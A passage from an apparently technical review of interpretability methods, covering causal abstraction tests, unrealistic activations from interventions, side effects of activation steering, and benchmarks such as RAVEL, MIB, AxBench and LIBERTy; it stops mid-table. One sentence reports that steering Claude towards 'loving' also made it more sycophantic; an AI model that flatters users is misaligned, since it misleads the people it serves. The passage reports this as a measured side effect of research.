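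This is a good reply to the charge that causal abstraction is empty, because it gives researchers a way to compare two maps that both score 100%. It helps less with choosing a map in the first place. Geiger, Harding and Icard expect the right limits to vary between systems and tasks, and some networks do use non-linear representations. Some small recurrent networks, for example, store a symbol in a vector's direction and the symbol's position in the vector's magnitude. A linear map could miss such a variable, but a more flexible map could appear to reveal one that the network lacks. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps if there is reason to expect linear representation. Otherwise, they see no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity, a problem that the debate over probes also left unsolved.

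### Activations the model never produces

Interventions can also mislead by creating activations that don't occur naturally, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* explains. The first example above produced h = (3, 2, 1), but in normal runs h₁ always equals h₃ and h₂ is always 0. The mismatch between h₁ and h₃ is harmless because the output ignores h₁, but the nonzero h₂ changed the output.

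Such divergence is difficult to avoid. Suppose that a network's normal activations fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. If a researcher takes the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), the result is (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin and so outside the circle. The paper proves that swapping coordinates will eventually produce unnatural activations unless the normal ones fill a box with sides parallel to the axes. It also finds divergence in practice with three common methods: adding a difference of means, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction, and Boundless DAS.

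Whether divergence matters depends on the claim. If later layers respond only to whether a coordinate is positive or negative, for instance, an unusual positive value won't affect a claim about which coordinate they use. A worked example in the paper shows a more harmful case. A small network receives an activation (a, b, c, d) and passes it to three units, each of which outputs zero if its sum is negative:

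unit 1 = 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5

unit 2 = b − 0.5

unit 3 = a + b − c − d

The network answers "A" if the three outputs add up to more than zero, and "B" otherwise. There are two normal activations for each class. The difference between the class means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to the B activations changes both answers to "A":

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
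| Normal A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Normal A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Normal B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Normal B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B after the addition: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B after the addition: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The second B activation becomes an "A" through unit 1, which a normal A activation also uses. The first becomes an "A" only through unit 3, which is inactive for every normal activation, so the paper calls this route a hidden pathway. Someone who looked only at the answers would count both changes as evidence that the network normally uses this direction to recognise class A. Moving the first changed activation to the nearest mixture of normal A activations, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), makes all three units inactive and returns the answer to "B".

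An intervention can also have an effect that appears only in some contexts. In a larger version of this network, the final answer also depends on a number that represents the context. After the same addition to the first B activation, the network answers "A" if this number is below 0.75 and "C" if it is above. Without the addition, the network never answers "C" when the number is below 1. A researcher who tested only values below 0.75 would miss the problem, and testing every context isn't feasible.

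### Keeping swaps realistic

The paper's proposed remedy is to penalise unnatural activations while DAS learns its alignment map. Consider the swap that sets the order of the names to ABAB in "Juana and Kristi … Kristi gave it to". If it works as intended, the new activation should resemble the normal one for "Juana and Kristi … Juana gave it to", which has the same names and the order ABAB. The method averages normal activations that have the right values for every variable, and uses this average as a target:

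penalty = ½‖h_new − h_target‖² − ½ cos(h_new, h_target)

total loss = DAS loss + ε × penalty

Here cos is the cosine similarity, and ε sets the weight of the penalty. In the experiment on Alpaca and price ranges, small values of ε reduced divergence without lowering IIA.

On artificial data with ten classes, a version of the penalty that applies only to the coordinates aligned with causal variables reduced measured divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 99%. When alignments were trained on some of the classes and tested on the others, the penalty improved IIA on the new classes, and alignments with more divergence generally did worse. This suggests that divergence harms performance in practice, at least in a simple setting.

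However, the penalty reduces both harmless and harmful divergence, and a small remaining difference could still activate a hidden pathway. The target also relies on the proposed algorithm to identify which normal activations have the right values. If the algorithm omits a relevant variable, the target will be an average over inputs that the network processes differently.

### Several algorithms for one network

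*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* showed that several algorithms may fit one network, and that the same algorithm may fit different parts of it, even when the map is simple and the activations are realistic. In this section's first example, the variable x aligns with both h₃ and v.

Wu and colleagues accept this as a basic feature of causal abstraction. A successful test shows that an algorithm and a network respond alike to a particular set of interventions, but not that they have the same structure. Testing more interventions can rule out some explanations. In the small network, swapping along the direction perpendicular to v gives an output of 1 − 5 + 1 = −3, whereas swapping h₂ alone leaves the output at 1, so an explanation that covers every hidden value can use only one of the two sets of coordinates. Wu and colleagues still expect large networks to often have several fully correct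 abstractions, especially if the algorithms are simple.

The alternatives don't always conflict, because one may be a less detailed version of another, as with the two boundary-checking algorithms for Alpaca. But the descriptions of the hierarchical equality circuit do conflict, because they differ on whether the circuit ever stores the comparison of the right pair.

A middling IIA is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the algorithm is wrong for all inputs or right for only some. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) developed a way to tell which in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. In their simplest example, they fine-tuned GPT-2 small to compute "(p and q) or r", where each letter stands for a condition that is true or false, and it reached 99.7% accuracy. They looked for the final answer inside the model and found a place in layer 7 where it had an IIA of about 0.78.

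To find out where the swaps failed, the researchers tested pairs of inputs and recorded whether swaps worked in both directions. They then searched for a large group in which at least 98% of pairs passed. In most of this group, "p and q" was false, so the final answer was the same as r. For these inputs, a feature that carried only r would therefore have looked like the final answer. When they added "p and q" as a separate variable and repeated the procedure, they could recover the rest of the algorithm step by step.

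This method can distinguish rival algorithms only if they predict different results for at least some swaps. Li and colleagues also knew the formula, which made the groups easy to recognise. With ordinary text, researchers would have to work out what the inputs in a group have in common.

### The controls a causal claim needs

These results don't make a high IIA worthless, but they show that it needs to be reported with other evidence. The following controls address the failures above:

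1. **An untrained network.** Researchers should repeat the search on the same architecture with random weights, using the same kind of map and the same amount of training. If the score is similar, it says little about what the model learned.
2. **The model's own accuracy.** An IIA well above this level suggests that the map is solving the task.
3. **New content in the test set.** For the two-names task, this means new names and sentence templates as well as new sentences. Makelov and colleagues tested their GPT-2 directions in this way, so overfitting to particular names can't explain the effect they found in the feed-forward block.
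4. **A swap of the whole component.** If a direction works but the whole component doesn't, its effect may come from a dormant path. Removing the disconnected part is a further check, but it is less exact in the residual stream, where later components together read every direction. Makelov and colleagues had to define "disconnected" there by what three attention heads ignore.
5. **A comparison with normal activations.** Besides measuring the distance, researchers can check whether a swap activates units that stay silent on normal inputs with the same variable values. This matters most for large interventions, such as the tenfold enlargement of the number circles in the calendar experiment.
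6. **Rival algorithms.** The test should include swaps for which the rivals predict different answers, and the results should show which inputs the preferred algorithm fails to explain.

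## Does changing one concept leave the others alone?

Steering Claude towards "loving" also made it more sycophantic. Side effects like this are easy to miss because experiments often measure only the concept they change. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a steering study can report a large effect on its target without measuring what else changed.

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether changing one concept also changes others. They labelled every sentence for several concepts, changed one concept inside the model, and measured all of the concepts.

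### Sentences with four known labels

They generated their sentences from a grammar, a set of rules that fills templates with randomly chosen words. This gave them 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each with four labels:

| Concept | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Voice | active, passive |
| Tense | present, past |
| Sentiment | positive, neutral, negative |
| Domain | news, science, fantasy, other |

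For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present-tense, positive and about science. The researchers could also repeat some combinations to make two values occur together as often as they liked. In most experiments, these values were "science" and "positive". The test sentences had no such correlation.

They ran the sentences through Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B and compared several ways of finding features. They trained linear probes on the labels. The unsupervised methods were ordinary SAEs, Top-K SAEs (which keep only the strongest features for each input), SpADE (an SAE that makes weaker assumptions about how concepts are arranged) and sparse shift autoencoders, which are trained on differences between pairs of texts. They applied the sparse shift autoencoders to the final layer and the other methods to a middle layer.

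### What the correlations suggest

Probes had the highest mean correlation with the true labels until the correlation between "science" and "positive" reached about 0.9. Their scores were steady until that correlation passed 0.5, then declined. Among the unsupervised methods, sparse shift autoencoders and Top-K SAEs did best. Sparse shift autoencoders' scores held up even at the highest correlation, possibly because sentiment still varied in the other domains.

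The DCI scores showed that most SAE features responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. A probe limited to ten features recovered most of the performance of a probe on the whole activation, except with ordinary SAEs, whose probes were still improving at 50 features.

From these results, Mueller and colleagues predicted that steering would be selective. If a feature responds only to tense, changing it should affect only tense. They expected any failures to come from steering too weakly, since one feature carries only part of its concept.

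### Scoring the side effects

To test the prediction, they chose the feature that correlated most with each value, such as "science", and set it to five times its highest level on the training sentences. They then used probes on the final layer to measure how much the log-odds of every value changed.

Suppose that steering the "science" feature has these effects:

| Value | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
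| Science | +3.0 |
| Positive | +2.0 |
| Neutral | −0.5 |
| Negative | −1.5 |
| Past | +0.6 |
| Present | −0.6 |
| Active | +0.4 |
| Passive | −0.4 |

The effect on the target is 3. The side effects total 6 when we ignore their signs. Mueller and colleagues define the feature's selectivity as the ratio of the two:

selectivity = |effect on its own concept| / (sum of |effects on other concepts|) = 3 / 6 = 0.5

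The other domains don't count as side effects, because making a sentence more scientific should make it less like news or fantasy.

A second score, independence, measures how far a concept responds only to its own feature:

independence = |effect of its own feature| / (sum of |effects of other concepts' features|)

If steering the features for sentiment, tense and voice changed the log-odds of "science" by a total of 10, its independence would be 3 / 10 = 0.3.

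Neither score has a maximum, and a score below 1 can still mean that the target effect is much larger than the average side effect. In the example, the side effects across seven values average 0.86, or 29% of the target effect. A change in tense also counts twice, once for "past" and once for "present". A "science" feature that changed its target and these seven values equally would have a selectivity of 1/7, or 0.14.

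### How selective were the features?

The table gives the mean scores, with the best score for any feature or concept in brackets. The correlation is between "science" and "positive" in the autoencoder's training data.

| Autoencoder | Correlation | Pythia independence | Pythia selectivity | Gemma independence | Gemma selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 0.1 | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.24 (0.49) | 0.25 (0.36) |
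| Ordinary SAE | 0.9 | 0.30 (0.40) | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.23 (0.62) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| Top-K SAE | 0.1 | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.43 (0.65) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| Top-K SAE | 0.9 | 0.49 (0.55) | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.76 (1.25) | 0.67 (0.85) |
| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.50 (1.67) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.37 (0.71) | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.72 (1.21) | 0.36 (0.83) |

Steering increased the target concepts but also changed others, which was not the failure the researchers had expected. Ordinary SAEs in Gemma had a selectivity of 0.25, meaning that the side effects added up to about four times the target effect. Even at the best selectivity in the table, 1.29, the side effects totalled 78% of the target effect.

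Correlated training data can't be the main cause of these side effects. They were already common at a correlation of 0.1, and raising the correlation to 0.9 made Top-K SAEs less selective in Pythia but more selective in Gemma.

Some of the side effects may come from the strength of the steering, since setting a feature to five times its normal maximum could activate hidden pathways. Mueller and colleagues report selectivity only at this strength, so we can't tell from their scores how selective weaker steering would be.

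### Effects that add up but still spill over

One possible explanation for the side effects is that features interfere with each other inside the model. To test this, Mueller and colleagues steered two features separately, added up the effects, and compared the total with the effect of steering both at once. They call two features disjoint if the results match:

effect of steering A and B together = effect of steering A + effect of steering B

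They tried strengths from 0.1 to 5 times each feature's maximum and measured the effects on "science" and "positive". The sums predicted the joint effects almost perfectly, with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00 for every autoencoder in both models. The match didn't get worse when the two concepts were correlated in the training data, though they had expected it to.

It may seem odd that features can avoid interfering with each other and still affect each other's concepts. A small example shows how this works:

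| What the researcher steers | Change in "science" | Change in "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| Science feature | +3 | +2 |
| Positive feature | +1 | +4 |
| Both | +4 | +6 |

The last row is the sum of the first two, so the features are disjoint. But neither is selective, because each changes both concepts. If *a* and *b* are the strengths of the two interventions, the table corresponds to:

change in "science" = 3a + 1b

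change in "positive" = 2a + 4b

Disjointness means that neither equation contains a term such as *ab*, whose size depends on both interventions. Selectivity would require the coefficients 1 in the first equation and 2 in the second to be close to zero. A pair of features can also be selective without being disjoint. If the equations were 3a + 2ab and 4b, each feature would affect only its own concept when steered alone, but steering both would raise "science" by 5 instead of 3.

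Making the features perpendicular doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the science feature has the direction (1, 0) and the positive feature (0, 1). If later layers read "science" with the weights (3, 1) and "positive" with the weights (2, 4), the effects are exactly those in the table. The effects depend on how the rest of the model reads the directions, which can't be determined from the angle between them.

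Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, also found interference between personality traits. Making the steering directions for five traits perpendicular didn't eliminate it. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) found that perpendicular directions help but are not enough to prevent interference, and its data suggest one reason. Hardly any of the examples used to find directions for warmth and sycophancy were warm without being sycophantic, so they provided little information for separating the two.

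The additivity result is more informative for some autoencoders than for others. Sparse shift autoencoders act on the final layer, where the probe also takes its reading. Adding two vectors and then taking a weighted sum always gives an additive result, so the high R² is close to guaranteed. The other SAEs act halfway through the model, and the later layers could have combined the two changes non-linearly, so their R² is a real finding about the model.

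Additivity could also help correct side effects. In the example, steering the science feature at strength 1 and the positive feature at strength −0.5 would leave "positive" unchanged and raise "science" by 2.5. However, the researchers tested only positive strengths, and this correction requires measuring the side effects first.

### Features that detect and features that control

Mueller and colleagues suggest another explanation: a feature that detects a concept in the input may not be the one that controls it in the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) had distinguished between these input and output features in Gemma-2.

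They began by multiplying each SAE feature's direction by the model's output vectors, which gave a list of the 20 tokens that the feature seems to promote most. They then calculated two scores. The input score is the share of the tokens that activate the feature most strongly that are also on this list:

input score = (top activating tokens on the list) / (all top activating tokens)

For the output score, they gave the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and strongly activated the feature. They took the listed token that the model now ranked highest and calculated:

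P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability of the token

The output score is P with steering minus P without it. It is high when activating the feature makes the model likely to produce one of the listed words.

A feature in layer 8 responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of only 0.000005. Steering strongly with it made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair, and "hair" was at the top of the feature's list.

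Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from each layer. High input scores were common in the first half of the model and high output scores in the last third, while features in between tended to score low on both. Few features scored high on both. When they removed features with low output scores, steering performance improved by a factor of two to three.

Mueller and colleagues first chose their features by correlation, which favours input features, and took most of them from a middle layer. They therefore repeated the experiment with features chosen by gradient attribution. This method multiplies a feature's activation by the rate at which the final probe's score changes with that activation, so it favours features that affect the output. The target effects grew much larger, but selectivity and independence fell slightly.

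The distinction between input and output features helps explain why a feature may steer weakly, but probably not why it affects other concepts. Both gradient attribution and the output score reward a large effect on the target without penalising effects on anything else. A search that penalised those side effects might find more selective features, but these experiments didn't include one.

Detection can be an even worse guide to control than these results suggest. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports 15 combinations of model and concept in which a direction detected the concept well but steering along it had the opposite of the intended effect.

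A feature's effect can also change with the context. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same SAE feature in up to 64 contexts and compared the changes in Gemma-2-2B's logits. They selected features for their role in changing which country the model assigns to a city. Among features with enough data, only 5 of 7,715 from ordinary SAEs and 14 of 1,167 from Top-K SAEs changed the logits in a consistent direction across contexts.

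A feature may be important even if its effect isn't consistent. In one task, each prompt defined its own labels for certain words. Removing nine Top-K features reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine others with similar activity left it at about 94%. None of the first nine had a consistent effect on the logits, perhaps because the right answer changed from prompt to prompt. A selectivity score averaged over many sentences could therefore hide large differences between those sentences.

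### Beyond four concepts and a probe

Mueller and colleagues used two small models, four concepts and sentences from a narrow grammar, and measured the output mostly with probes rather than by examining the text the models wrote. On ordinary sentences, each probe identified its own concept accurately and the others no better than chance, which suggests that the probes weren't the source of the side effects. But this check didn't cover the unusual activations that strong steering produces, and probes may respond to those in unexpected ways.

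In later work, *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) found side effects without relying on probes. They steered three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, using difference-of-means directions, and had a language model rate the resulting text for 67 behaviours from 1 to 4. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs they tested showed a significant side effect, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random directions changed the ratings by only about 0.007 points, so disturbing the model in an arbitrary way doesn't explain the results.

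Many of these behaviours are related by definition. A more concise answer usually explains less, whatever direction a researcher uses. About 64% of the variation in the effects came from one pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers. Mueller and colleagues' concepts are a cleaner test because a sentence can combine any tense with any domain. The ratings are another weakness. A second language model agreed closely with the first, but human raters reproduced its ordering for only 4 of 15 behaviours.

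Some side effects went in only one direction or even reversed. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The angle between the two steering directions can't explain this, because it is the same whichever one the researcher steers. Ong and colleagues instead predicted the effect of steering A on behaviour B like this:

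predicted effect on B = r_B · (W v_A)

Here v_A is the steering direction for A, W estimates how later layers transform it, and r_B is a probe for B. Swapping A and B changes the calculation, so A's effect on B and B's effect on A can have opposite signs. Among the largest predicted side effects, the predicted sign was correct in 68–78% of cases, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign.

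Larger models can show the problem too. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) examined 136 concept vectors in reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters. Steering towards a broad mathematical concept in texts about a narrower one moved the broad concept more than most others, but its median rank was only between 17th and 48th, so many other concepts moved further.

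Some side effects are small. In *PERSONA* (2026), steering a model to be more nervous also made it more careless, but only 18% as much. This is a fairly selective result for one pair of traits with correlated vectors. But if eight other traits each moved 18% as much, the selectivity would be 1 / (8 × 0.18) = 0.69, within the range of Mueller and colleagues' averages. Small side effects can add up, and testing only one extra concept would miss most of them.

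*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) found that side effects generally grew with the target effect, so a method can look selective just because it has little effect. The comparison also included ordinary prompting, which can have side effects too. No activation steering method offered a consistently better trade-off between target effect and side effects than prompting did.

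## How do the methods score where the answer is known?

Mueller and colleagues could measure side effects because they generated the sentences themselves and knew every label. A claim about a model's mechanism is harder to check because nobody has a correct description of the mechanism to compare it with. If two methods find different features for the country a city is in, both may look plausible, and we need an independent fact to choose between them.

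Benchmarks provide known answers by narrowing the question. The answer may be a fact about the world, the prediction of a proposed algorithm, a concept someone wrote into a text, or a causal model researchers used to generate the text.

### Moving Paris to another continent

In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested features using facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. A feature for a city's continent should control the continent and nothing else. To test such a feature, they ran Llama2-7B on "Paris is in the continent of" and replaced the feature's value with its value from a sentence about Tokyo. The model should then answer "Asia". After the same swap in "People in Paris speak", it should still answer "French".

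The cause score is the share of swaps that change the target attribute as intended. The isolation score is the share that leave the other attributes alone. The final score is their average:

disentanglement = (cause + isolation) / 2

A continent feature with a cause score of 80% and an isolation score of 60% would get 70%. These are the averages over all attributes, using the best layer for each method:

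| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DAS, also trained to isolate | 60.1% | 65.6% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Raw neurons, also trained to isolate | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| Raw neurons | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| Linear probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| SAE | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Principal components | 39.5% | 39.1% |

The scores are less impressive than they look because a feature with no effect can still average about 50%. If the model answers every prompt correctly to begin with, such a feature scores about 0% for cause and 100% for isolation. The SAE scored slightly below 50%, perhaps partly because its reconstruction error can change answers that should stay the same.

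The SAE was also small by later standards, with 16,384 features, and a classifier chose its features by what they detected rather than what they controlled. More recently, SAEs in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) scored 0.717 on the version of RAVEL in SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs. That score came from a different model and procedure, so we can't tell how much of the difference is progress.

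A method can also score low because of how the model stores attributes. All five supervised methods struggled to separate country from language, and latitude from longitude. Llama may store the attributes in each pair together, in which case no method could score 100%. The highest possible score is unknown. Huang and colleagues also searched only the last token of each entity's name, so they would have missed attributes stored elsewhere.

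### Finding circuits

RAVEL covers one kind of knowledge. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a broader benchmark with one track for circuits and another for causal variables. Its tasks are the two-names task, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The variable track also includes cities from RAVEL.

To score a circuit, they keep its connections intact and give everything outside it the values from a different input. They then measure the model's preference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the other input's answer:

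faithfulness = (circuit − empty circuit) / (full model − empty circuit)

If the preference is 4 for the full model, −4 for an empty circuit and 2 for the proposed circuit, faithfulness is 6 / 8 = 75%. Because larger circuits usually do better, Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten sizes and combine the results in two ways. The performance ratio is the area under the faithfulness curve (higher is better), and the model distance is the area between the curve and 100% (lower is better). The two can disagree because a circuit can exceed 100% faithfulness by leaving out components that reduce the preference for the right answer. This raises the performance ratio but makes the circuit a worse description of the model.

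The best methods used gradients to estimate the effect of swapping each connection, which is much faster than making every swap. On the two-names task in GPT-2, their model distance was 0.03, compared with 0.75 for random circuits.

A low distance shows that a circuit behaves like the model, but not that it contains the right connections. To test the connections, Mueller and colleagues followed an earlier project, InterpBench, and trained one model to carry out the two-names task with a circuit they had specified. They used AUROC to measure how well each method ranked the true connections above the others. Two gradient methods scored 0.71 and 0.81. Making every swap individually scored 0.28, below the 0.44 from giving connections random scores, although it had the lowest distance of any method on GPT-2, at 0.02. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran this slow method on too few examples,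 and that the effect of changing one connection may not predict the effect of changing many.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on MIB, in which three teams submitted new circuit methods. Combining the scores of several methods raised the best performance ratio for GPT-2 on the two-names task from 2.30 to 2.43. The published results include no InterpBench scores for the new methods, so we don't know whether they are better at finding the true connections.

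### Finding variables with DAS, neurons and SAEs

In the variable track, the known answer is an algorithm's prediction. The schoolbook addition algorithm carries a one from the units column for 17 + 25 but nothing for 30 + 47. If a researcher replaces the carry feature in the first sum with the one from the second, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

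DAS learns new directions for each variable. Mueller and colleagues trained a mask to select which neurons or SAE features to swap, so every method used information from the algorithm. The table gives IIA averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Variable and model | DAS | Raw neurons | SAE | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a colour question, Gemma-2 | 95 (97) | 84 (99) | 73 (90) | 61 (100) |
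| Position of that answer, Gemma-2 | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
| Position of a science answer, Llama-3.1 | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| The carried one, Llama-3.1 | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |
| A city's continent, Gemma-2 | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
| A city's country, Gemma-2 | 57 (67) | 53 (65) | 49 (56) | 49 (57) |

Swapping the whole activation at the right layer is enough to transfer an answer. Transferring only the position of the correct choice is a harder test, since the model has to combine the source's position with the base's letters. For example, if the correct choice is second in the source, the model should give the letter of the second choice in the base.

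DAS had the highest average on nearly every task, and raw neurons had a higher average than SAE features in every comparison that included both. DAS's lead is unsurprising, because its training maximises the quantity that the benchmark measures. The SAE result is more informative, because even when a trained mask selected the features, those from large public SAEs matched these variables no better than raw neurons did.

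A low score can be hard to interpret. For the carried one, it could mean that Llama represents the carry in a way these methods can't capture, or that Llama doesn't use the schoolbook algorithm. The second explanation became more plausible when Feucht and colleagues found that the same model represents sums as positions on circles.

As in RAVEL, a feature with no effect can get a respectable score. In MIB's city questions, half the prompts ask about a different attribute from the one under test, so a feature with no effect would score about 50%. The SAE's average of 49% for country is therefore no evidence that it found the country. Because of this problem, *PLOT* (2026) tests swaps that should change the answer separately from swaps that should not, although the accuracies in its main text usually average over both.

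Chance variation is a smaller concern. MIB's scores come from single runs, but when *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) repeated one of its own experiments on the benchmark three times, the results varied by ±0.9 points. Most gaps between DAS and SAEs are at least ten times as large.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) raises a more serious doubt about DAS by re-examining CausalGym, a 2024 benchmark of linguistic tasks that scores the size of an effect instead of accuracy. At every model size, DAS typically scored two to three times as high as swapping the whole activation, but it was more selective at only two of the nine sizes. DAS swaps only one direction within the activation, so its larger effect suggests that training has found a direction that exaggerates the variable's normal influence. MIB is less prone to this problem because a larger effect counts only if it produces the predicted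 answer.

One team in the competition made significant gains in this track with low-dimensional and non-linear maps. But Sutter and colleagues had reached near-perfect IIA on untrained models with non-linear maps, so such gains need to be compared with results from an untrained network before anyone credits them to the model.

### Steering against a plain prompt

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared these methods with prompting and fine-tuning, the ordinary ways of controlling a model. They sampled 500 concepts from the labels of public SAE features for Gemma-2. The training examples for each concept were answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote to include it, plus ordinary answers. The detection test also contained decoys that used a related word in a different sense.

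To test steering, they gave the model everyday instructions while pushing it towards the concept. A language model then rated each response 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. If any rating is zero, the whole score is zero, as happens when a model repeats "bridge" endlessly. The table gives averages over two layers in each of two models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

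| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which trains one direction for detection and steering at the same time.

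SAEs did badly at both detecting concepts and steering the model. Choosing SAE features by how well they detect a concept raised detection AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score. The linear probe was one of the best methods for detection but one of the worst for steering. These results support the distinction between features that detect a concept and features that control it.

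The high detection scores are less impressive beside the word-count baseline. A classifier that only counted words, without using Gemma's internals, scored 0.914, so many of the concepts must be easy to recognise from vocabulary. Poor feature labels weaken the steering comparison. Another language model labelled the SAE features automatically, often by the tokens that activated them, and a feature can't steer towards its label if the label is wrong. Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels explain at least part of the SAEs' performance.

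Later work has mostly tried to choose or label the features better. When Arad and colleagues kept only features with high output scores in the 9-billion-parameter model, SAEs beat every other activation-based method at layer 31 and reached 90.7% of the best method's score at layer 20. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) selected features by how they changed the model's confidence in tokens, which raised the average SAE score in Qwen-2.5-3B from 0.171 to 0.399.

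Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic labels. They collected posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts, and matched each SAE feature to the tag it predicted best. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature. With the best 50 matches from each site, SAEs scored close to AxBench's published result for LoRA but below prompting. This is good evidence that the original labels lowered the SAEs' scores, but weaker evidence that SAEs equal LoRA, because the LoRA score came from different concepts and layers. The new tags were also easier targets, since prompting scored higher with them too.

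Selection may not work equally well everywhere. *From Input to Output* (2026) tested filters on AxBench's 500 concepts in the 2-billion-parameter model. Its own filter, which uses descriptions of both what activates a feature and what the feature does to the output, beat no filtering by 23.2% and the output-score filter by 30.5%. This implies that filtering by output score was about 6% worse than not filtering at all. Without filtering, the average score was only 0.140, while prompting had scored 0.731 at the same layer in the original benchmark.

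### Texts with a known cause

Someone who uses a model to screen job applications may care more about whether an applicant's race changed the result than about the model's features. *CEBaB* (2022) was the first benchmark to test explanations of how a concept affects a model's output under controlled changes. People edited restaurant reviews to change one of four concepts, and researchers compared each explanation with the actual change in the model's output. But a human edit is only a guess at how the text would have read if the concept had been different.

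Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, remove the guess by generating the texts from a causal model. They wrote one for each of three tasks: screening CVs, detecting diseases from forum posts, and predicting from an interview whether a nurse will experience workplace violence. In the nursing model, one equation sets the nurse's department:

department = 0.5 × gender + 0.4 × race + 0.4 + noise, rounded to a whole number

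Suppose the nurse is a man (1) and African American (0), and the noise is 0.7. The sum is 1.6, which rounds to 2, the code for psychiatric care. GPT-4o then writes the interview from all the concept values, a template and some facts about the nurse's life.

To create a structural counterfactual, the researchers change the gender to female (0) and keep the noise, template and life facts the same. The sum falls to 1.1, so the department becomes 1, intensive care. GPT-4o writes the interview again with the new gender and department, always choosing its most likely next token so that no new randomness enters. This follows Pearl's three steps for counterfactuals, except that the researchers recorded the background conditions and don't have to infer them.

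The effect of a concept on the output for one text is:

individual effect = f(counterfactual text) − f(original text)

Here *f* gives the model's probability for each possible answer. If the probabilities of no violence, verbal violence and physical violence change from (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) to (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), the effect is (+0.2, −0.1, −0.1). The causal concept effect is the average output with the concept set to its new value minus the average output with it set to its old value. It includes indirect effects, such as those that pass through the department.

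Toker and colleagues score an explanation by how far its estimates are from the true effects and by order-faithfulness, how often it correctly orders the effects of two changes. If changing gender raises a probability by 0.1 and changing age raises it by 0.3, an explanation that gives 0.02 and 0.05 has the right order but the wrong sizes. Random guessing would get the order right about half the time.

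They tested explanations of five models. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, T5 and a small Qwen model on the generated texts, and prompted Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o without fine-tuning them.

| Method | Error (0 is best) | Order-faithfulness (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, with a model fine-tuned on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching by predicted concepts | 0.44–0.45 | 0.69 |
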